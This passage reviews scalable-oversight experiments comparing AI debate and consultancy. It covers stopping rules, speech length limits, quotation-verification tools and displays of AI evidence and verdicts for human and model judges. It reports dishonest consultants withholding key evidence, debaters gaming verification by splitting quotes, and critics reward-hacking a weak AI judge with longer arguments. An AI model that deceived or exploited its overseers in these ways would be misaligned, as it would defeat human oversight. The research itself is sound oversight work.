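| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only setting in which an average round raised the judge's score by more than the penalty of 0.05 bits per round. In the other three settings, judges would have scored better on average by entering 50% at the start and leaving.

Judges could be right 74% of the time and gain almost no information because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose four judges start at 50% and all finish 90% sure, three of them correctly. Each of the three gains 0.85 bits, while the fourth loses 2.32. The average gain is about 0.06 bits, or about 0.01 bits per round if they took four rounds.

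Human consultants gave judges slightly more new quoted text per round than two debaters combined (402 characters against 362), but they could leave out key evidence. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence. Even a claim without a quotation carries some weight if the opponent has had a chance to refute it and hasn't.

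GPT-4 was a worse debater and consultant than humans were. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at defending false answers, so judges were right more often with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant (87%) than with an honest one (74%).

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, and 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). The comparison also wasn't fully controlled. The mix of participants and their experience differed because debates began in February 2023 and the researchers developed consultancy only in June. This result needed a larger replication.

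### Stopping too early

Two kinds of mistake came directly from the stopping rule. In 25% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after switching answers, so nobody could respond to the reasoning behind the switch. The figures for consultancies were 8% and 4%.

The researchers had expected judges to continue because the penalty for each round was small. They suggest that judges stopped anyway because reading and answering another round takes time and effort, which the formula doesn't include.

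As a remedy, they propose requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides. The software could do this by disabling the button that ends the debate. It should probably also waive the penalty for compulsory rounds, so that judges don't lose points for rounds they didn't choose.

It's hard to say how many mistakes this would prevent. With 84% accuracy in 154 debates, there were only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages correspond to roughly six and two debates. The error analysis also covered only wrong verdicts. If many judges who stopped after one round were right, stopping early may be less harmful than it looks, and the rule would make those judges read more with no benefit. Raising the reward for a correct verdict, which Michael and colleagues also suggest, would let judges decide when to stop.

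If debaters know from the stopping rule which round is the last, they can make a false claim in it without fear of a reply. Michael and colleagues think this may be one reason earlier experiments with one or two fixed turns found no benefit from debate. They recommend that debaters always have to argue as if another round might follow.

### Three fixed rounds, with and without questions

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed debates and consultancies on QuALITY stories at three rounds instead of letting the judge decide when to stop. They considered three the minimum for a real exchange, because debaters can criticise each other in the second round and defend themselves in the third. They also wanted to avoid the early stopping that Michael and colleagues had found.

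The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of every speech, and the software kept the one that another copy of GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive. Debaters wrote simultaneously in each round. Judges entered a confidence between 5% and 95% and, after training, got no feedback on their answers.

The study had four conditions:

| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
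| Debate | The judge reads a finished debate in which nobody asked questions | The judge can write to the debaters after each round |
| Consultancy | The judge reads a finished conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions | The judge questions the consultant directly |

The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and the quality of their explanations. They didn't use accuracy, because in real oversight nobody would know the correct answers. The final test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgments. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). These results are stronger evidence than Michael and colleagues had, and they show that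 debate can beat consultancy when AI models do the arguing.

#### Why the judge's questions made no difference

Judges were equally accurate in debates whether or not they could ask questions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge direct the debate towards what they are most unsure about.

One likely reason is that a debater's opponent has read the story and is already looking for weak points. The judge hasn't read it, and can't ask for a passage without suspecting that it exists. The researchers' analysis of wrong verdicts fits this explanation. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In only 5% had that debater failed to answer the judge's question. The 5% understates the problem in interactive debates because it includes static ones, where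 judges couldn't ask anything, but poor quotations were clearly the bigger problem.

Each debate also had only two points at which a question could still get an answer. The test can't rule out a small benefit, either. If the 953 judgments were spread evenly over the four conditions, each had about 240, so a difference of five points could have gone undetected.

This result seems to conflict with the pilots, in which debates without judge participation went badly. But the pilot debaters also decided when to stop, whereas Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds. Judge participation may have mattered mostly because it kept debates from ending too early. Human debaters may also have needed more guidance from the judge than GPT-4-Turbo did.

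The result makes static debate attractive to study designers. Every judge can read the same text, nobody has to wait for a model to reply, and new judges can read old transcripts. The argument for dropping questions is weaker in consultancy, where no opponent can ask them.

### When extra rounds help

Khan and colleagues also tried up to six rounds, but only with language models as judges. Accuracy increased with the number of rounds in consultancy but not in debate. In debate, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got considerably worse after two rounds.

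Their explanation for consultancy is that the judge asks another question each round, which makes the judge less inclined to believe the consultant. Correct and incorrect consultants both became less persuasive over the rounds, but accuracy still improved, so the incorrect ones must have lost more persuasiveness. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore came from general wariness, which would be less useful with an adviser that was usually right.

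In debate, the opponent supplies criticism from the second round onward, so a fifth or sixth round adds little new. Debaters often repeated quotations. Longer transcripts were also harder for weaker judges to evaluate, and the researchers suspect that debaters with the wrong answer became more persuasive over time. They think better quotations from the honest side might reverse this.

An extra round can still help in debate if it gives one side its only chance to reply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model solves a mathematics problem and a critic then argues that the solution is wrong. In the basic version, the critic has the last word. The trained model learned to exploit a weaker AI judge sooner, but letting the solver answer the critic offset this. Checking which claims have received a reply therefore makes more sense than counting rounds.

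People may respond to extra rounds differently from language models. Of the 16 judges who completed Khan and colleagues' feedback form, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. This preference doesn't show that more rounds would have made them more accurate.

### How long a speech should be

Length limits serve different purposes for AI judges and human ones. AI judges tend to prefer longer arguments even when they are worse. When Khan and colleagues had models compete with target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words, a GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the longer arguments more often. For their main experiments, they asked debaters for about 100 words and rejected anything under 70 or over 150.

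Training makes the problem worse, because a model rewarded for winning will learn whatever wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes early runs without a length limit, in which the critic's objections grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words, with a penalty for going over, stopped this. But they sometimes left the critic too little room to explain an objection clearly, even when more detail might have helped the judge. This experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show that people have the same weakness or that 150 words is the right limit for them.

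For human judges, the main concern is how much they can read attentively. Carro and colleagues chose 100 words per speech for this reason, which makes a three-round debate about 600 words long. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words, and Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000.

Khan and colleagues gave human judges both short speeches of 80 to 110 words and long ones of 300 to 350. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all their set-ups, including these two, so length doesn't seem to have had a large effect. In their survey, 56% of judges found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference.

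A pilot can show whether a limit is too tight. In Michael and colleagues' study, human debaters used 88% of the characters they were allowed, while human consultants used 67%. If writers keep reaching the limit, it may be cutting off explanations that the judge needs, so it's worth reading some of those speeches before deciding whether to raise it.

No word limit can guarantee that the judge can follow an argument. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran in 2020, a dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that neither side could confidently locate the mistake, though both knew there was one. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their debates about stories, where debaters could usually point to a passage. They recommend letting debaters write free text, a format that Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine critically in *Investigating the limits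 of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

A designer could also have the two models work together instead of as opponents. They would find the exact point on which they disagree, examine the evidence for it, and give the judge either a shared answer or the remaining disagreement. This could spare the judge a lot of reading, but it needs a different stopping rule, because the exchange naturally ends when the models agree, and two copies of the same model may agree on the same mistake.

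### Judges who already hold a view

Judges start with an opinion on many real questions, unlike questions about obscure science fiction stories. The protocol then has to change their minds when they are wrong without leading them to abandon correct answers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with factual claims about COVID-19. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with skeptical ones. GPT-4o argued in both protocols, which had three rounds and let judges ask questions. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each protocol.

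Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). The difference was largest for judges with mainstream beliefs, who finished at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Skeptical judges improved with both, and debate's 4.7-point advantage in that group could have been due to chance.

Consultancy did harm mostly when a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer. This happened in 140 sessions, and judges kept their answer in only 49% of them. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a correct answer in 23% of all consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

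Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people had weaker opinions. Their study included 507 people across five experiments. The main debate result comes from 92 of them, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below 50%, so one might suspect that people simply changed their answers at random and drifted back towards chance. The individual changes suggest otherwise:

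| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultants moved people away from the truth about as often as towards it, while debate mostly moved them towards it. Consultancy also raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

However, people read the debate as a finished transcript but held a live chat with the consultant, so the protocols differed in format as well as in the number of advisers. The groups were also so small that the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be chance. Rahman and colleagues avoided the difference in format by letting judges ask questions in both protocols.

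Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges benefit from discussing a debate with one another afterwards. Groups talked for three to ten minutes with a coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so the extra stage added time without improving accuracy.

The table shows the human-judge results. Readers can compare the two protocols within each row, but the tasks differ too much to compare accuracies between rows.

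| Study | Who argued | Rounds | Could debate judges ask questions? | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Judge decides | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Judge decides | Yes | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Tested both ways | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | Yes | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | No | 58% | 49% |

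Debate is about ten points ahead in every row except the one with GPT-4, which argued poorly. This lead appears with and without questions, and whether the length is fixed or the judge chooses it. How well the debaters argue seems to matter more than either setting.

### Choosing the settings

A study that compares two oversight methods should normally fix the number of rounds. If judges decide when to stop, they will probably continue longer on hard questions, and researchers can't separate the effect of the extra rounds from the difficulty of the questions. Three rounds is a reasonable default because it allows a criticism and a reply. Asking judges for their credence after every round takes little time and shows whether the last round changed it.

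Letting the judge choose when to stop makes sense when the study is about how much oversight people can do in a given time. The software could require two rounds, penalize any further rounds and set a maximum. Since the penalty of 0.05 bits didn't account for the effort of reading, researchers should also record how long each round takes and report accuracy per minute.

Static transcripts are an inexpensive way to find out how many rounds human judges need. Researchers could generate debates without telling the models which round will be the last, cut each transcript after one, two, three or more rounds, and randomly assign each judge to a length. Every group would then judge the same questions and read the same arguments in the rounds they share.

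## Giving judges quotations they can trust

A judge who can't read the source can't directly check whether a debater is describing it accurately, so studies with hidden texts often include a tool that marks verified quotes. The mark guarantees only that the words are in the source. A verified quote may still misrepresent the source, and judges have reached many wrong verdicts after reading accurate quotations.

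The idea predates the debate studies described so far. In 2019, Perez and colleagues ran debates in which models could only extract statements from a text. In 2022, Menick and colleagues trained DeepMind's question-answering model GopherCite to support its answers with verified quotes.

### How the software checks a quotation

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' study were language models, which sometimes misquote a text or make a quotation up. The tool handles each quotation in four steps:

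1. The debater puts tags around the passage.
2. The software changes the passage and the whole story to lower case and strips out the punctuation.
3. It searches the story for the passage as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it labels the passage verified. If not, it labels the passage unverified.

Let N(x) be the text x after step 2. The software verifies a quotation q from a story s exactly when N(q) is a substring of N(s).

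The software ignores quotations without tags. Kenton and colleagues, who adapted the system, told their AI judges to treat words in ordinary quotation marks as unverified. Khan and colleagues also showed the labels to debaters in later rounds and told them to point out when an opponent had offered no direct quotes.

Suppose the source contains this sentence: "Captain Orrin promised, if the flood stayed below the wall, to open the gate at dawn."

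| The debater quotes | Difference from the source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "To open the Gate at dawn!" | Capitals and punctuation | Verified |
| "to open the gate at dusk" | One changed word | Unverified |
| "Captain Orrin promised to open the gate at dawn" | A missing clause | Unverified |

All three labels are reasonable. Cutting the clause turns a conditional promise into an unconditional one, so the judge should be suspicious of that quotation. But a debater can give the same false impression by quoting "Captain Orrin promised" and "to open the gate at dawn" separately. Both passages match the source, so the judge sees two verified quotations with the condition missing. An honest debater who shortens a long sentence with an ellipsis gets an unverified label, because the remaining words aren't continuous in the source.

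Plain string matching has several other weaknesses:

- **Punctuation can carry meaning.** "No, prisoners escaped" and "No prisoners escaped" are identical once the comma is gone.
- **A match can start in the middle of a word.** A simple search finds "he signed the order" inside "she signed the order". Comparing whole words prevents this.
- **The speaker may be lying.** If a character in the story tells a lie, a debater can quote it exactly and get a verified label.
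- **A slip looks the same as an invention.** A quotation with one harmless typing error gets the same label as one with no basis in the story.

The software could distinguish small copying errors from invented quotations by measuring how much of each quotation appears in the source. In their analysis, Khan and colleagues counted a debater's quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and shared no short runs of words with the story. An interface could use a similar measure to label some passages as close matches and show the source's wording beside them, so that the judge could see whether the difference matters.

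Small formatting differences can also break the matching. *Are LLMs really that gullible?*, AlmightyPeanut's small replication with a weaker model, found that debaters put quotation marks inside the tags, which would make an accurate passage fail a literal comparison. Removing stray characters from both ends of the passage solved the problem. In a more robust design, the debater would give the start and end positions of a passage and the software would copy the text, so copying errors couldn't occur.

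### How quotations appear on the judge's screen

Michael and colleagues' interface highlighted verified quotes in yellow. It also listed them in story order in a side panel, which helped judges see how they fitted together in longer debates. Published transcripts also give each quotation's position in the story. A consultant could quote up to 500 characters per turn, twice a debater's allowance.

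Where quotations appear in the story can matter a great deal, as it did in the debate about why the spy Pashkov sold arms to some Cubans. Debater B, who had the wrong answer, quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans during the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." Debater A's quotations about the stolen car and the invoice came from later in the story. In the final message, the judge noted that all of A's evidence came after B's, which made sense if Pashkov had befriended the Cubans and then betrayed them. A transcript alone shows quotations in the order debaters use them, so a judge could easily miss their order in the story.

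The character limit kept most of the story hidden. The average debate revealed 3.5% of it (about 970 of 27,700 characters), and the average consultancy revealed 5.8% (about 1,600). Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that judges relied on the exchange with the debaters rather than continuing until they had read much of the story. The low percentages are also encouraging for questions about bodies of text too large for any judge to read in full.

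But a tight limit gives debaters an excuse for leaving things out. The judge in the Pashkov debate twice asked B for the whole passage around the arms sale. B eventually replied that it was too long and quoted as much as would fit. The added text showed Pashkov slipping an invoice into his pocket, which supported A's account that he later planted it in the car.

### Whether verified quotes improve verdicts

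Khan and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They had debaters and consultants use only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, including the judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

The researchers think this happens because free text makes lying easier. A debater defending the wrong answer can invent events or misrepresent real ones. If only quotes are allowed, that debater has to find real passages that seem to support the answer, and the side with the correct answer usually has better passages to choose from.

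They still used both quotes and arguments in the main study, because the combination is more natural to read and closer to how people use language models. They did not repeat the ablation with human judges, who might respond differently. A few isolated lines from an unfamiliar story can be hard to understand unless someone explains who the characters are and what has just happened.

The ablation also can't show how much the verification labels contribute, because it had no version in which debaters used unchecked quotations. AlmightyPeanut came closer to testing this by running debates with and without the verification system. GPT-4o-mini debated 100 QuALITY questions and judged each debate twice, with the order of the two sides swapped. It was right in 112 of 200 judgments with verification and 115 of 200 without.

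This is only weak evidence against verification. The judge did barely better than chance, and the order of the answers affected its accuracy much more than the labels did. With verification, it got 78 of 100 judgments right when the correct answer came first, but only 34 when it came second. A judge this biased probably couldn't have benefited much from better evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to trust them, so a label may fail because the judge ignores it.

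Judges seem to pay attention to quotations. Of the 16 who returned Khan and colleagues' feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Unverified quotes also rarely hurt the honest side. Among the cases with wrong verdicts, 3% of consultancies contained unverified quotes from an honest consultant, and no debates contained any from the honest debater. But neither finding shows that the labels made judges more accurate.

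A direct test would give every judge the same transcripts but hide the labels from a randomly chosen half of the judges. This would isolate the effect of the display, since both groups would read speeches by debaters who knew that software would check their quotations. A third group could read debates written without checking, which would show whether the tool also makes debaters quote more honestly.

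Until someone runs such a test, researchers should be careful about applying results from hidden-text debates to settings without verified evidence. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions this way, because without it a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. The tool may also matter less when judges can read the source. Elasky and Nakasako, summarizing earlier experiments, write that debate shows promise when judges depend on quoted evidence but loses its advantage when they have the full text.

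### How accurate quotations can mislead

Michael and colleagues also ran a consultancy on the question about Pashkov, in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. The consultant quoted real passages about Pashkov's mission and Cuban agents buying small arms, and repeated his remark about a disturbance near the United States. This time there was no opponent to bring up the stolen car, and the judge got the answer wrong.

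In 74% of the consultancies that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultants chose passages that made their answer plausible and avoided ones that would have disproved it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

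A debater can quote a passage that an opponent leaves out, but must find it first. As the previous section noted, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates with wrong verdicts.

Better searching won't help when no short passage settles the question. A character's motive, for instance, may become clear only over many scenes. Khan and colleagues judged that in 26% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. In 14%, reaching it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. A quotation tool favors whichever answer has a memorable sentence to support it, and that could sometimes be the wrong answer.

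#### Getting at the missing context

Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions in which participants discussed debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. Their advice to judges facing a consultant included the following:

- Ask the consultant to extend particular quotations, giving line numbers.
- Ask for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't covered, even if you pick them at random.
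- Describe a version of events in which the other answer is right. The consultant then has to look for evidence against it, which gives you more chances to catch a lie.
- Ask for evidence that disproves the other answer. If you ask for evidence that supports it, a dishonest consultant can just reply that there isn't any.

These tips come from experience, and the researchers did not test them separately. They also depend on the consultant cooperating. The sessions produced advice for dishonest consultants too, such as appearing to comply with a suspicious judge's requests.

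The software could do some of this work instead, with a button beside each verified quote that shows the text immediately before and after it, whether or not the debater wanted the judge to see it. In the invented example, this would reveal the condition in Captain Orrin's promise. It would not reveal a decisive passage 20 pages away, so an opponent would still be useful.

Showing more context also makes the task easier. Adding 250 characters on each side of a 250-character quotation triples how much of the source the judge reads. A study could allow each judge a fixed number of expansions and record which ones they used, so that researchers can distinguish an improvement in oversight from the effect of reading more of the story.

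### When a few checks make verdicts worse

A small experiment in 2026 found that giving AI judges a way to check claims can make their judgments worse. It used 106 questions about three invented worlds, each with a page-long description. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both with access to the description, debated each question three times. The judge didn't have the description, but it could query another model to check whether the text supported a particular statement. That model was supposed to answer yes, no or not addressed.

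The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this test covered only 39 debates.

Two problems explained most of the cases in which checking turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Sometimes the checking model rejected a true statement. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed. The checking model answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", which unfairly hurt the honest side. In other cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as support for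 that debater's answer. False rejections were more of a problem for the larger judge, and irrelevant confirmations for the smaller one.

The experiment isn't strong evidence that checking harms human judges. It included no people, and a more reliable checking model might have prevented much of the harm. The larger judge was almost perfect without checks, so checking could hardly have improved its score. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

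Judges could still easily mistake a confirmed quotation for a relevant one. A yellow highlight or a green tick beside a quotation may make the whole argument look sound, even if the passage has nothing to do with the question. The label "These words appear in the story" could reduce this risk because it is clearer than "verified", which a judge might read as an endorsement of the debater's claim. The interface could also ask the judge to mark whether each important quotation supports one answer, the other or neither. This would take extra time, but judges would assess a quotation's relevance separately from its authenticity.

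### Errors in the check and errors by the person

A check can be too weak to expose a false claim, or the person using it can make a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives each problem its own error rate:

- The probability that a check passes a false claim even when the person carries it out correctly.
- The probability that the person carries out the check incorrectly.

In its protocol, a person questions a model about one fixed claim. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails, accept it once enough checks have passed, and reject it by default if they run out of rounds.

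Suppose each check passes a false claim at most half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the person makes a mistake on at most 5% of checks. A false claim then survives one check with probability at most 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and n checks with probability at most 0.55ⁿ. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim survives n checks with probability at least 0.95ⁿ.

| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
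|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 3 | 17% | 86% |
| 6 | 3% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 60% |

More checks protect better against false claims, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If the person's error rate is 1%, five checks are enough to keep both kinds of wrong verdict below 5%. If it is 5%, no number of checks can guarantee this. Making a check easier may therefore be more useful than adding another one.

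A verified quote is weak evidence when nobody can challenge it. The software almost never makes a mistake when checking a quote against the text, but a debater with a false answer can choose an accurate quote every time, so the check may never expose the false answer. Ten verified quotes from a lone consultant have the same problem as one. Quotes become more informative when an opponent has read the same text and can answer them.

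Random spot checks don't share this problem, but they can be inefficient. In the earlier example of a schedule with one conflict among 20 requirements, a person picking different requirements at random has to check 19 of them for a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Spot checks save much more work when a false claim would violate many requirements.

#### How often people get checks wrong

The proof takes both error rates as given. Its accompanying simulations used only language models, so they don't show how reliable people are. Error analyses of debate studies offer some clues. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25% of the debates with wrong verdicts. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of such debates. Because both figures cover only wrong verdicts, they don't give designers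 the rate at which people fail a particular check.

Researchers could measure this by mixing in items with known answers. They might show judges a quotation with its surrounding text and ask whether the context changes its meaning. Half the quotations could leave out a condition or mislead judges about who is speaking, and the other half could be fair. Researchers could then count how often judges miss a problem and how often they see one that isn't there.

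Breaking a long review into small checks might reduce mistakes, but only if each check is enough easier than the full review to make up for having several of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a person checking the product of two matrices. Under the paper's assumptions about mental effort, five small randomized checks meet the accuracy targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not.

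Arguments in ordinary language are harder to divide than matrices. The same paper describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A designer who shows quotations one at a time should therefore also let somebody see the whole argument.

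### Evidence beyond quotations

Quotations work well for questions about a fixed text, but other subjects need other kinds of evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters should be able to run code when arguing about a program and link to web pages when answering open-ended questions. For unsettled scientific questions, debaters might propose experiments for the judge to carry out. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematical debates and experimental data for physics.

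Other tools check claims that don't copy the source word for word. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into small factual claims and checks each against a knowledge source. This can catch a false paraphrase, which a quotation tool misses. But deciding whether a source supports a claim takes more judgment than comparing two strings, so an interface should show the judge the relevant passage along with the result.

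A conclusion may not follow from the facts cited for it, even if they are all correct. Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, object that debate provides little verifiable evidence for its final judgments. They have expert models argue only for answers consistent with the models' own beliefs, so a debate takes place only when the experts disagree. However, two models can still agree on a false answer. An interface could make the step from evidence to verdict easier to examine by asking judges to select the quotations that decided their verdict and explain in a sentence how they support it.

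## Showing evidence, reasoning or a verdict from an AI assistant

An AI assistant that checks a claim can show a judge the passages it found as evidence, its reasoning about them, its verdict, or all of these. Jain and colleagues compared nine such displays on statements where the AI was unsure. Judges did best when they saw only the evidence. Adding reasoning and a verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made judgments much worse when it was wrong.

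### The assistant and its five outputs

Judges had to decide whether a single sentence from a chatbot's reply was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and three trained fact-checkers had rated each one. Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check these sentences with a search engine. The model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, copies the most useful passages, and assesses whether they support the claims.

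The paper includes an example about whether strawberries provide a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs each day:

| Output | What the judge sees | Strawberry example |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The AI's queries, with links and snippets | Results for a query about the recommended daily amount |
| Evidence | A numbered list of word-for-word quotations with links | Adults need 40 mg a day; 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg |
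| Reasoning | Each claim, with an explanation that cites the evidence | Strawberries are a good source because they contain this much |
| Verdict | A rating for each claim and for the sentence | Accurate |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high, with a percentage | High (95%) |

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people working without it averaged 75.1%. The researchers therefore focused on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right about only 60.5% of these, and people did better on their own.

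In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were in, Sophie Bridgers describes the set-up as a kind of sandwiching. That description fits the sentences overall, but on these 280 the assistant was less accurate than the judges it was helping.

### Ten groups of judges

The researchers recruited people online and divided them into ten groups with an average of 72 people each. Nobody took part in more than one group. One group had no AI help, and each of the others saw a different display:

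- One group saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the evidence.
- Six saw different combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence.
- One saw two full traces side by side, without confidence scores. One trace argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, as in a debate with a single round and no replies.

Everyone could search the web, including the group without AI help. The assistant's evidence therefore had to be more useful than what people could find themselves, which is a harder test than comparing it with no evidence.

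The table shows the main results for the 280 sentences. "No clear change" means that the difference from the unassisted group was not statistically significant.

| Display | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
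| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposed traces | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

One chart in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the other results. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the two unassisted scores combine to

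0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4%.

Evidence with search results was the only display that significantly beat no help (p = 0.023). It raised accuracy by eight points when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, showing people its evidence, reasoning and verdict together seems to have cut their accuracy to about 45%, some 16 points lower than with no help. The paper gives no exact score for this case, so this estimate comes from the other two scores for that display. The gain when the AI was right mostly offset the loss when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

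The two opposed traces neither helped nor hurt, and judges may have ignored them. This display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in which each side can answer the other.

#### How strong the result is

The experiment compared nine displays with one unassisted group, which makes a chance finding more likely. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.006. Showing evidence did significantly better than only two of the other displays, the opposed traces and the verdict with confidence. The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict is better established (p < 0.001 with or without the confidence score).

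In a second run of the evidence display, 264 people averaged 75.1% on the same sentences, but some of them had already practised the task in earlier experiments. In a later wave with more practised judges, showing evidence no longer gave a significant benefit.

The scoring may also have affected the results slightly. Judges could answer that they were unable to assess a sentence confidently, and the researchers counted this as wrong. A display could therefore have raised judges' scores just by making them more willing to commit to an answer.

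#### Warnings, bonuses and time

In every display, the box around the AI's output described it as experimental and possibly misleading, and a label beside the verdict said that it could be incorrect. Judges still over-relied on the verdict. The warnings may have reduced this over-reliance, but there is no way to tell because no group saw the verdict without a warning.

Paying judges for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a follow-up, judges earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted judges' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Judges who saw reasoning and a verdict still did much worse on these sentences than unassisted judges with the same bonus. Evidence also helped less when judges could earn the bonus. Judges with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help 68.9%, a difference that could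 be due to chance.

All nine displays made judges slower. Judges took longest with search results alone, probably because they had to read through them to find anything useful. Evidence also added a lot of time, perhaps because judges followed the links. A study that pays by the hour should compare judges who see the evidence display with unassisted judges who get the same extra time.

### Why evidence may work better than a verdict

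Jain and colleagues think the evidence display can still help judges when the AI's conclusion is wrong, because finding a relevant web page and interpreting it correctly are different skills. If the AI finds the right page but misreads it, a judge who sees only the quotation can still reach the correct answer, while one who also sees the AI's explanation may adopt its mistake.

With the display, judges also have to read the quotations and decide what follows from them, whereas a verdict lets them skip this step. The researchers compare this with other designs that make people think before they accept advice. They didn't measure how carefully judges read, though, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

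Evidence may also have done no harm because the quotations shown to the judges who scored 64.0% were mostly good, as they can be even when the verdict is wrong. If so, the experiment shows that judges can manage when a wrong verdict is withheld, but not that they can resist bad evidence.

To find out, researchers could have experts rate the quotations as sound or misleading without seeing the AI's verdict. They could then compare judges' accuracy across the four combinations of sound or misleading quotations and right or wrong verdicts. The cases with misleading quotations would be the most informative, because an assistant could mislead judges through its choice of evidence, as the dishonest consultants did.

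### When more help would be better

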